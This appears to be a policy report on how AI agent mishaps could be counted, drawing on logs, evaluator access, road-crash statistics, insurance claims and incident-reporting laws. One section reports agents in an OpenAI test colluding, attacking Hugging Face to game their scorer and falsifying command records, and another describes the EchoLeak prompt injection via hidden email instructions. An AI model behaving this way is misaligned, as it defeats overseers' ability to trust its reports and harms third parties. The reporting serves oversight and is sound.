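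A complete activity log for PocketOS should show how the agent came across the token and whether anyone had told it to delete anything. The model's reasoning in such a log calls for some caution, because what a model writes doesn't always match how it reached its decision.

System documentation covers the exact version of the model and the product, how the company trained the model, and what has changed since the last version. Investigators may also need access to the same version and settings to rerun the task. Knowing the exact version helps them count mishaps, because they can group those that involve the same system.

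Tool records cover what each tool allowed the agent to do, how the agent got access, and the state of the tool before, during and after the run. In the PocketOS case, they would include what the token permitted and what the storage volume held before the deletion. The before-and-after records are probably the most useful for counting mishaps, because they can show whether anything was lost.

Public reports rarely include an agent's logs. Ezell and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers found in 2025. A malicious email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal private data. The public advisories described the attack but left out the details that would show why Copilot complied. Without its logs, nobody outside Microsoft could tell whether the model had mistaken the hidden instructions for the user's or had recognised that they weren't and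 followed them anyway.

The missing details are often sensitive, and companies have little incentive to share them. Companies may also be unsure whether a written record of a mishap could expose them to legal claims. OpenAI's feedback form let people include a conversation's identifier, but only OpenAI could use it to look up the conversation.

### Logs that expire

A company can share only the data it has kept. When Ezell and colleagues checked in May 2025, Anthropic kept data for 30 days by default, but could keep it for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. An agent that deletes the wrong folder for an honest customer wouldn't normally trigger that exception, so evidence of misuse could outlast evidence of accidents.

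A time limit also favours mishaps that people notice quickly. Suppose that users take a day on average to notice a wiped database and 60 days to notice an overwritten file. If the delays follow an exponential distribution with average m, the share of mishaps that users notice within T days is

1 − e^(−T/m)

If the provider deleted logs after 30 days, users would notice almost every wiped database while its log still existed, but only about 39% of the overwritten files. They could still report the other 61%, but the provider would have no log to check. The delays in noticing damage are invented for this example, but any fixed limit has this effect when people notice some kinds of damage later than others.

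Some logs never reach the provider's archive. In 2025 both OpenAI and Anthropic offered approved customers contracts under which the provider stored nothing by default. Ezell and colleagues suggest that strict eligibility rules for these contracts could reduce certain incidents, such as misuse. That is plausible for misuse, but vetting customers does little to prevent accidents, such as an agent deleting the wrong folder. A deployer that runs a downloaded model on its own machines may hold the only log, if its software saved one.

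Ezell and colleagues propose that companies keep complete logs for an initial period and extend it when a case needs investigation. Companies could also keep logs for longer where mishaps are more likely or more serious, such as when an agent can make purchases from a user's account. This would help with damage that nobody has noticed yet, unlike an extension after a complaint.

Privacy law and confidentiality agreements can prevent even a willing company from keeping or sharing logs. A car rental firm's log, for example, might include the names and bookings of people who never used an agent or agreed to be in its logs. Trade secrecy protects other parts of the record, such as how a company trains and instructs its model, so it is more likely than privacy rules to hide why the model acted as it did, and less likely to hide what happened to the user.

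### Six days inside OpenAI

The most detailed outside study of agent logs so far is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which covers the break-in at Hugging Face. In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent had to exploit a flaw in a piece of software. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. According to the study, the agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages through a shared software store. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

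A registry that merges reports of the same event would count this incident as one mishap, while a count of runs would give about 700. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the main model involved was an internal prototype that the company never intended to release.

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free computing credits. OpenAI agreed to seven questions about how the agents had behaved, reasoned and cooperated. The agreement excluded OpenAI's own investigation and the effectiveness of its safeguards. It also excluded the question most relevant to counting mishaps, which was whether the attack belonged to a broader pattern of similar incidents.

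The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems, but they could request data. On the first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts found by a simple search for the agents' message board, including some the investigators already had. This brought the total to about 1,300 and led to substantial revisions of the report. An investigation limited to the original two days would have missed most of the evidence.

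Wijk and colleagues also checked how complete the larger set was by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and trying to find the action that had written each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. Because many transcripts had gaps, they estimated that they had a little over 90% of the activity itself. Someone could check a count of mishaps the same way, by sampling unwanted deletions from a host's records and looking for them in the provider's logs.

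The investigators estimated that about 7% of the transcripts contained some falsified records of commands, because agents had experimented with ways to mislead the scorer. All the examples they found were small tests and easy to spot. They found no case in which an agent had edited its log afterward, but they couldn't rule it out. The 7% comes from agents that were trying to deceive a scorer, so it is weak evidence about ordinary customers' logs. But because agents can falsify records, an investigator should compare an agent's log with records the agent could not alter.

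Nobody could read all this material in six days, since a single transcript could run to millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes). The investigators delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that they didn't notice for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of an early chart. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and once failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious. Even with full access to logs, a count may still be inaccurate if the logs are too long for anyone but another AI system to read.

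OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the models' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. Wijk and colleagues say that, apart from what they note in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that they considered whether a critical report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their findings, but a company's power to refuse future access can affect what investigators publish.

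### Evaluators who stay longer

METR had tried a broader arrangement before the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The Decoder reports that METR documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies. This kind of exercise can find cases at several companies, which a provider cannot do by searching its own logs.

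In the autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI began to let evaluators work inside their companies for longer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team would have "employee-like access". According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the team has six members and Anthropic can't veto their reports. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November.

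Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give details of their own agreements. The terms differ considerably:

| Evaluator and company | Subject | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wijk and colleagues at OpenAI | Agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face attack | Six days; about 1,300 transcripts | OpenAI could redact any non-public information |
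| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments | "Employee-like" | Anthropic can redact non-public information but has no veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | OpenAI can request redaction of confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; a handful of models, with selected tests and past transcripts | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |

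None of OpenAI's four agreements appears to cover ordinary customers' runs. The company says the first assessments concentrate on models during training and internal use. METR's planned work at OpenAI comes closest to a search for unreported mishaps. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes terms under which METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind, including failures that existing tests and monitors may have missed. The results could show how much the company's monitors miss, but not how many customers have lost files.

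Critics say that OpenAI has offered less access than it promised. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged employee-like access in September, but Transluce says its own access isn't comparable to that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal chat. Employees may know about a mishap that no monitor flagged, so limits on talking to them could affect what evaluators find. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the assessments, and that evaluators can ask to speak to people it hasn't approved in advance.

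Evaluators can also find it hard to publish what they learn from employees. According to the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research can use information from these conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Readers can at least learn that information is missing. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Transluce will likewise list the access it requested and what OpenAI declined.

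Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems during training, though it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work.

### More access, more redaction

Shortly before Anthropic's announcement, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they worried about their trade secrets. Two METR reports on Anthropic show what can result.

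The first was Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which covered part of the company's August report. The reviewers worked under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication, and their only source was the company's own internal report. Anthropic redacted nothing from their review.

The second was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help competitors.

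The evaluators with less access had fewer redactions in their reports, probably because they had seen fewer secrets. A report without redactions therefore isn't necessarily more informative. For a count of mishaps, it would be more useful to know which logs the evaluators could search and whether they chose the sample themselves.

### Should more people see the logs?

Wider access to logs creates security risks. A complete log of the PocketOS run could contain the token that the agent used, so everyone who received a copy would become another possible target for thieves. Attackers already target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public AI models in March and probed its systems in May, when they tried and failed to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses. Anthropic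 also argues that making some safety information public would help malicious actors.

Much of this risk comes from sharing the text of the logs, which a count doesn't require. A provider could publish how many complaints its staff had confirmed and how many deletions its safety checks had blocked. A total would also need a measure of exposure, such as the number of runs, which companies may regard as confidential. OpenAI removed some figures about the length of its transcripts from the Hugging Face report to protect its intellectual property. But a provider could publish mishaps per million runs without revealing the number of runs. Outsiders would have to trust how the company defined mishaps and searched for them.

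A sampled audit could test them while exposing far fewer people's data. Suppose that 100,000 of a provider's runs in a year include a large deletion. Auditors read a random 1,000 of these, or 1%, and find 20 in which the agent deleted something against the user's instructions. That suggests about 2,000 such runs in the year, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1,300 to 3,100. The auditors would need to draw the sample themselves, or at least check how the company drew it. OpenAI selected the first set of Hugging Face transcripts for signs of intrusion, so the set was suitable for studying an attack but couldn't show how common such behaviour was.

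Companies can also give access only to investigators who work on company premises and devices, as OpenAI does with Transluce. This keeps the logs in one place, but the public then has to rely on the investigators' judgement. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that safety standards can't develop from opaque judgement. She wrote this a month after publishing the Hugging Face report with Wijk and Greenblatt, so she had first-hand experience of the difficulty. Ezell and colleagues suggest publishing some of the incident data or regularly reporting trends to an oversight body. A count of mishaps would suit either approach better than most evidence about AI risk, because its main result is a number.

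According to The Decoder, METR has proposed that AI companies systematically log cases in which agents violate people's intentions and let outsiders investigate the most serious ones. The logs would be more useful than the investigations for counting mishaps, since a few serious cases can't show how common the lesser ones are.

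## How are road crashes counted, and how much do police and insurers miss?

As with AI agent mishaps, no single record covers every road crash in the United States. Drivers report some crashes to the police, others to insurers, and some to nobody. But the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, has several overlapping sources and a published estimate of what the police miss, while no such estimate exists for AI agent mishaps.

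### Deaths, police reports and claims

Deaths are the most completely counted crash outcome. The federal government has kept an annual census of them since 1975. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, puts the 2024 total at 39,254 in *Fatality Facts 2024*.

Even this census misses some deaths because it includes only people who die within 30 days of a crash, as Blincoe, Miller and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)*, a study for NHTSA. Death certificates for 2019 revealed another 1,878 deaths from crashes, which adds about 5% to the census total of 36,355. Many of these people died at home, in hospices or in nursing homes. Researchers know the size of this gap because death certificates form a second list that other officials compile for another purpose.

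For less serious crashes, NHTSA relies on a national sample of police reports. Police may not file a report if the damage falls below a threshold, which is $300 in Arizona but $3,000 in Hawaii and Vermont. In Pennsylvania, the test is whether a vehicle needed towing. The same damage could therefore be recorded in one state and not in another. Police also judge injuries at the scene without medical training. About 26% of the pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists whom police recorded as uninjured did have injuries.

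A new sampling method can change the estimated number of injuries even if the true number stays the same. The estimated number of injuries in police reports rose from 2.25 million in 2010 to 2.74 million in 2019. Blincoe and colleagues attribute the rise to a more accurate sampling system that NHTSA introduced in 2016, and think the true number was fairly stable.

Insurance claims capture many crashes that police reports miss, because a driver who wants money for repairs has to tell the insurer. In a 2010 survey, NHTSA's contractor asked drivers whom they had told about vehicles damaged in crashes that left the occupants unhurt:

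| | Told the police | Did not tell the police |
|---|---|---|
| Told an insurer | 58.4% | 20.4% |
| Did not tell an insurer | 5.8% | 15.3% |

Insurers learned of 79% of these vehicles, and police learned of 64%. Only interviews with a sample of households revealed the 15% that neither knew about. Insurance can also discourage reporting, since some drivers don't report crashes to avoid higher premiums. They may file a claim for a wrecked car but not for a scratched bumper.

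### Where the 60% and 32% come from

Blincoe and colleagues estimated how many crashes of each kind were missing from police reports in 2019:

| Worst outcome of the crash | In police reports | Not in police reports | Share missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage only | 4.39 million | 6.50 million | 59.7% |
| Injury | 2.22 million | 1.04 million | 31.9% |
| Death | 33,621 | 0 | 0% |

Overall, police reports missed about 53% of crashes. The survey alone, which covered 2,299 crashes, implied that about 30% went unreported, according to Safe Home Alabama's *National Telephone Survey of Reported and Unreported Motor Vehicle Crashes*. A similar survey in 1981 put the share at 47%.

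The estimates differ partly because Blincoe and colleagues also used insurers' records, which contained many more damage claims than the survey suggested. Police may also decide that a crash reported by a driver is too minor to write up. For injuries, the researchers raised the survey's unreported rate by about half to include passengers the interviews missed. The 60% and 32% are therefore estimates from several sources, and they apply reporting rates from around 2010 to crashes in 2019.

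The share of missing cases falls as injuries get worse. Police reports missed about 34% of people with minor injuries, 27% of those with moderate injuries and 6% of those with serious ones. This ascertainment bias makes fatal crashes look about twice as common as they are, since they make up about 0.5% of crashes in police reports but an estimated 0.24% of all crashes.

### Miles and insured years

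Road safety researchers usually measure exposure in miles driven. NHTSA recorded 40,901 deaths in 2023 over about 3.25 trillion vehicle miles, or 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles. Between 1949 and 2019, annual deaths rose 20%, while deaths per 100 million miles fell 84%, from 7.13 to 1.11.

Insurers can also measure exposure in insured vehicle-years. One vehicle-year is one vehicle insured for a year, or two insured for six months each. Insurers know this figure exactly from their own contracts, but it counts a taxi the same as a car that is rarely driven. Suppose a robotaxi drives five times as far in a year as a family car and crashes half as often per mile. It would have two and a half times as many crashes per vehicle-year, even though it is safer on any given trip.

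### When one side reports almost everything

Companies that run automated cars must report many minor collisions that human drivers would not report. Suppose automated and human-driven cars each have 100 damage-only crashes over the same distance. If the companies report all of their crashes and police reports include only 40% of those involving human-driven cars, the automated cars will appear to crash two and a half times as often.

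In *Rise of the machines*, a study for IIHS, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) tried to remove this distortion. They started with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement*. The cars involved can drive themselves without supervision under certain conditions.

IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes how the researchers next removed hundreds of redundant records and discarded events in which the automation was off, the car was not on a public road or no real crash took place. That left 736 crashes. They read the details of each and judged that a reasonable person would have told the police about only 22% of them. A crash that set off an airbag met this standard, but one in which somebody complained of pain and then left the scene did not.

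Waymo was the only robotaxi company that had published its driverless mileage. It had 64 crashes that passed the test over about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same places had 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. If 22% of Waymo's reported crashes also passed the test, the company had reported about 290 driverless crashes, or 5.8 per million miles. Comparing that raw rate with the human rate would have made Waymo appear to crash more often than people.

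The test depends on the researchers' guesses about what drivers would report. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the researchers don't consider reading crash descriptions by hand a sustainable way to monitor safety. Waymo's cars also often drove empty, which lowers the injury rate because fewer people can be hurt.

### The Standing General Order

The federal records exist because of an order that NHTSA first issued in 2021 and has amended three times. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025, requires listed manufacturers and operators to report a crash if the automation was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended.

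A company has five days to report a crash if somebody died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, a vehicle hit a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, or the crash involved an automated car and led to a vehicle being towed away. It must report less serious crashes of automated cars by the middle of the following month. The deadline runs from when the company learns of the crash, and even an unverified news story or customer complaint counts as notice. Late, incomplete or false reports can bring penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

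Before the 2025 amendment, an automated car scraping its underside while turning into a car park counted as a reportable crash. Less serious crashes are now generally reportable only if expected property damage exceeds $1,000, but smaller damage still counts if the automated car was the only vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or object. The new rule therefore mainly removes minor collisions in which someone else ran into the automated car. This could raise the share of reports in which the automated car hit something, even if the way it drives hasn't changed.

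The amendment also generally requires only one report per crash when several companies were involved. Mengesha and colleagues compared robotaxi reports from 2024 and 2025, which include crashes reported before and after these changes, so part of the 42% fall in crashes per million miles may come from the narrower rule.

Reporting is unequal even when the law requires it and the thresholds match. IIHS notes that automated cars carry expensive sensors, so a bump that costs a human driver nothing may do more than $1,000 of damage to a robotaxi. Companies also risk penalties if they fail to report, while many drivers ignore the reporting rules.

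The order also doesn't require companies to disclose how far their cars drive. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that its counts are not adjusted for mileage or fleet size, and that a manufacturer with better telemetry may report more crashes simply because it learns of more. This applies especially to driver-assistance systems in private cars, where the manufacturer may not learn of a crash unless the owner reports it. Providers of AI agents also differ in how much they learn about their agents' mishaps.

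### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo publishes its own analysis, which covered 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. It compares vehicles in crashes per million miles:

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference | Human rate adjusted for underreporting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower | Yes, by 32% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower | No |
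| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower | No |

The Waymo figures come from its reports under NHTSA's order, and the figures for human drivers come from police reports and mileage estimates for the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and concentrates on outcomes that both kinds of record should capture. The vehicles' speed changed by less than 1 mph in 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Waymo says nobody can yet produce a reliable figure for such collisions among human drivers.

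Crash rates also depend on whether one counts crashes or the vehicles involved. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, police record one crash over 200 miles. If a robotaxi travels 100 miles and hits another car, its company reports one crash over 100 miles. The robotaxi's rate looks twice as high, although the robotaxi and the two human drivers each had one crash in 100 miles.

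To adjust for underreporting, researchers can divide the reported rate by the share of crashes that people report:

adjusted rate = reported rate / (1 − u)

With an unreported share, u, of 0.32, the adjustment raises the human injury rate by a factor of about 1.5. Without it, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower. The finding that Waymo has a lower injury rate therefore doesn't depend on the adjustment. The airbag comparison, which isn't adjusted, shows an 82% difference, and IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes with its own method.

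Errors in the estimated unreported share, u, matter more when most cases go unreported. A Waymo FAQ answer gives this share as 69.7% for damage-only crashes, but Blincoe and colleagues' figure is 59.7%. The higher figure is probably a typo, and the headline results don't use it, but it would raise the adjusted human rate for such crashes by a third. The problem could be far worse for AI agents. If we estimated that between 1% and 4% of cases of agents losing files are publicly reported, the true number could be anywhere from 25 to 100 times the count.

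Waymo acknowledges that underreporting may vary between cities and that its error margins don't include the uncertainty in the 32% estimate. Waymo also reports its own crashes. IIHS relied on reports that Waymo filed with the federal government, so its similar result supports the method but can't show that Waymo reported every crash. However, Waymo would risk penalties if it hid an injury crash, and the people in the other car could report it to the police.

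Another remedy is to use insurance claims for both automated and human drivers. A study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re uses third-party claims, which are made by someone other than the insured. It compares claims against Waymo with those against people driving the latest generation of cars, a stricter test than comparing Waymo with the average driver. Because the injured party decides whether to claim, the result depends less on how thoroughly Waymo and human drivers report their own crashes. But people may be quicker to claim against a large company than against a private driver, which would make Waymo look worse.

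### Crashes and agent mishaps side by side

Road crash statistics depend on six things that are mostly missing for AI agents, though agents could have some version of each:

| | Road crashes | Agent mishaps now | What agents could have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent recorder | Police, at many crashes | Usually nobody | Records from the company hosting the data |
| Duty to report | Drivers, above a threshold; companies, under NHTSA's order | Narrow laws on serious incidents | A wider duty for providers and large deployers |
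| Payment for reporting | Insurance claims | Occasional refunds | Insurance that explicitly covers agents |
| Unit of exposure | Miles driven | Users, hours, runs or turns | Risky actions, such as large deletions |
| Outcome that is hard to hide | Death | Long public outages, at best | Public records of the worst losses |
| Measured undercount | Surveys and insurers' records | None | Surveys of users and checks of logs |

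A hosting company such as Railway is the closest equivalent to a police officer at a crash scene, because an AI agent normally can't change the company's records. But the company doesn't know whether anyone wanted a deletion, whereas police rarely have to ask whether a driver meant to crash.

Agents have no unit as convenient as the mile, because a run may be one short request or several days of work. Large deletions would be a better unit for one kind of mishap, because each one gives the agent a chance to destroy something valuable. But if a new model deletes things twice as often and makes the same proportion of mistakes, its rate of mishaps per 1,000 large deletions stays the same while users lose twice as much. A provider would therefore also need to publish the number of deletions per run.

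AI agent mishaps have no outcome that is recorded as reliably as a road death, and this may be the hardest gap to fill. A death leaves a body, a death certificate and usually a police file, but a company can restore a wiped database and tell nobody. Even Amazon's 13-hour outage became publicly known as a possible agent mishap only after two months, and through four insiders. Without one category that is almost fully counted, it is hard to tell how many mishaps are missing from the others.

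A survey would be easier to arrange because researchers wouldn't need a provider's permission. They could ask a random sample of agent users whether an agent had destroyed any of their data in the past year and whom they had told. The sample might have to be very large, however. Crashes damage about one vehicle a year for every 13 registered, so interviewers soon find people who have had one. If one agent user in 1,000 had a mishap each year, a survey of 100,000 users would find only about 100 people who had one. It would also miss losses that nobody had noticed, which are probably more common with files than with cars.

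Agent mishaps could be much easier to record than road crashes, because providers and deployers could log most agent runs in full, whereas a human driver's scrape in a car park may leave no record. Waymo's sensors already record its cars' driving in a similar way, which is why it can report collisions that barely changed anyone's speed.

More complete logs could also make agents look worse than people. Suppose a company searches all its agents' logs for mistaken deletions and compares the number with the mistaken deletions its engineers have admitted. The agents will probably have the higher count, even if they make fewer mistakes. The company could use the crash researchers' remedy and count only losses that are likely to leave a record whether an agent or an engineer caused them, such as those that required restoring a backup.

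### Could insurers count agent losses?

Insurance could provide claims data for agents, as it does for cars. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that insurers should pool this data, though its lead author works for a company that specialises in insuring AI and would benefit from a larger market.

Most cover for agent losses is now "silent", meaning it comes from cyber, professional liability and general liability policies that weren't written with agents in mind. If an agent deletes a business's database, the insurer may file the claim as a cyber incident without recording that an agent caused it. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI risks, which would remove those losses from claims data.

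Insurance policies that explicitly cover AI agents could produce better records than a news database, because customers would have a financial reason to report mishaps and insurers would have one to check the claims. The paper suggests making a structured forensic report a condition for settling major claims. It also proposes a shared database that would record the model and product version, the estimated loss, the root cause and any available tool logs.

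Insurers would know how many policies they had sold, but a policy-year, like a vehicle-year, doesn't measure use. One customer may run ten agents a week and another a million. The paper recommends that insurers work with model providers to track how much their customers use AI, mainly to set prices. Insurers could also use those figures to calculate claims per run.

Claims would still miss many mishaps. Most people who use agents at home wouldn't buy such a policy, and a business wouldn't claim for a loss smaller than its deductible, the part it has to pay itself. A $10,000 deductible would keep small losses out of the count, just as Hawaii's $3,000 threshold leaves out crashes that only dent a door. Some businesses would also absorb larger losses to protect their premiums or reputation. Losses that nobody notices, such as a missing file, would go unclaimed too.

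Insurers may not share what they learn, either. In the early years of cyber insurance, they tended to keep claims data to themselves because it helped them set better prices than their competitors. The paper says antitrust law doesn't stop US insurers from pooling claims data, so the main obstacle is competition. It also cites evidence that insurers have sometimes helped customers hide damaging information to protect them from lawsuits, so it concludes that some mandatory disclosure will probably be necessary.

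For now, the paper has to rely on public sources. It built an index of AI incidents from entries in the AI Incident Database, disclosures by OpenAI, disclosures by Anthropic, and lawsuits. It compared this with an index of AI use based on user numbers, messages, the volume of text processed and business spending. From 2023 to 2025, the incident index rose 3.8-fold and the usage index 19-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%.

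That ratio still combines the mishap rate with the probability of reporting. If AI systems had become no safer, the reporting probability would have to have dropped to about a fifth of its 2023 level to explain the fall. According to the paper, underreporting in the AI Incident Database has probably grown. The company disclosures depend on how much each company invests in detection, and they include harm the company prevented. Lawsuits depend partly on how the legal market responds to AI, and many are settled out of court.

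The result also depends on which series go into the index. Without the AI Incident Database, the ratio falls to 31% of its 2023 level instead of 20%. Removing one or two series at a time still left a clear fall in 44 of 45 combinations, so recorded incidents probably grew more slowly than use. But the series include banned accounts, reports of child abuse material and copyright suits, so the index is very weak evidence about how often agents delete files. The paper describes the index as a noisy signal.

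Claims data would be closer to the events, but past claims might not predict future ones well. Three companies supply the models for more than 80% of deployments, according to the paper, so one faulty update could cause thousands of losses in a week. Agents also change much faster than cars. The paper estimates that the length of task they can complete alone doubles about every four months. If a claim took a year to settle, new agents could by then handle tasks eight times as long. A shared database would be more useful if insurers entered each claim when the customer filed it and corrected the details later.

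## Would a legal duty to report close the gap?

The EU, California and New York have passed laws that require some AI companies to report serious incidents to the authorities. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction with a reporting duty specific to AI. Legislators wrote these laws mainly for disasters, so most agent mishaps fall below the reporting thresholds.

### Who must report what

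| Law | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a code of practice | August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | National authorities or the AI Office | 2, 10 or 15 days | August 2026 on paper, later in practice |
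| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if lives are in imminent danger | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | A state office | 72 hours | 2027 |

The two EU articles share a definition of "serious incident", which appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). An incident is serious if an AI system directly or indirectly causes a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

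The reporting deadlines come from the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), not from Article 55 itself. Companies can sign the code to help show that they comply with the article. Signatories have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to health or property. They then update the report at least every four weeks and send a final version within 60 days of resolving the incident. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, most of the relevant providers have signed, and the Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026.

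Article 73 also took effect on 2 August 2026, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* notes, but it applies only to high-risk systems. In July the EU postponed the rules that decide which systems are high-risk. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as law enforcement, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Until then, the duty seems to bind no one.

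The American laws are narrower. Mengesha and colleagues say they apply to a handful of developers and cover only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control. California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, covers a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury.

None of these laws makes companies publish their reports. According to the European Commission's *Article 73*, national authorities must tell the Commission about every serious incident. The AI Office is part of the Commission, so the Commission should end up with both sets of EU reports, but Mengesha and colleagues found that nobody has a mandate to combine or publish them. The Act's confidentiality rules protect things like trade secrets and investigations, so they wouldn't obviously stop the Commission from publishing a yearly total. California's emergency office is due to send the state legislature an anonymised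 annual summary from 2027.

### Four mishaps under these rules

| Event | Article 73 | Article 55 and the code | SB 53 and RAISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes a startup's database | Normally no | Probably not if the data comes back; perhaps if it doesn't | No |
| An agent deletes a freelancer's files | Normally no | No | No |
| A released model breaks into another company | Normally no | Yes, within five days, if the breach is serious | Probably not, unless someone is hurt |
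| An unreleased model does the same during a test | No | Doubtful | Probably not, unless someone is hurt |

If the PocketOS deletion had happened in the EU with all the rules in force, the agent wouldn't normally have counted as high-risk, because it was a coding agent for a car rental business. The European Commission explains that AI agents have no category of their own under the Act, so an agent is high-risk only if its use is. When the Commission proposed the Act, it estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements.

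That leaves Article 55, which would apply to Anthropic as the provider of the model, but not to Railway as the host. Anthropic would have to decide whether the lost data amounted to serious harm to property. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) is the closest thing to an official test, although it was not written for Article 55. Its factors include whether the property can still serve its purpose, whether the owner can restore it, and how the loss affects people's livelihoods. It also suggests that the damage should exceed 5% of the purchase price, which is hard to apply to a company's own bookings because they have no purchase price. PocketOS had its data back within two days and Anthropic would have had 15 days to report, so the case would probably have been resolved before the deadline.

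Under the draft, the permanent loss of essential records such as a hospital's patient data can count as an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, which must be reported within two days. The same command could therefore lead to an urgent report or none, depending on whose data it deleted and whether a backup worked.

The draft also leaves out incidents caused by unexpected user errors. Amazon blamed "user error" for the outage in which, according to insiders, its agent Kiro deleted an environment. A company that sincerely believed this explanation could conclude that it had nothing to report.

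A freelancer's lost files fall below every threshold. A fault that wiped 10,000 people's folders might qualify, because the draft says that scale should be considered when judging seriousness. But the code lets signatories put several similar incidents in one report, so the AI Office might receive a single report for all 10,000 losses. The code also calls for any patterns that seem connected to a serious incident, including totals of near misses. Small losses could therefore reach the regulator, but only as part of a report on a serious incident.

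### Break-ins and the date of discovery

The code lists cyberattacks among serious cybersecurity breaches. If a customer's agent running a released model broke into another company's systems, the model's provider would probably have to report it within five days.

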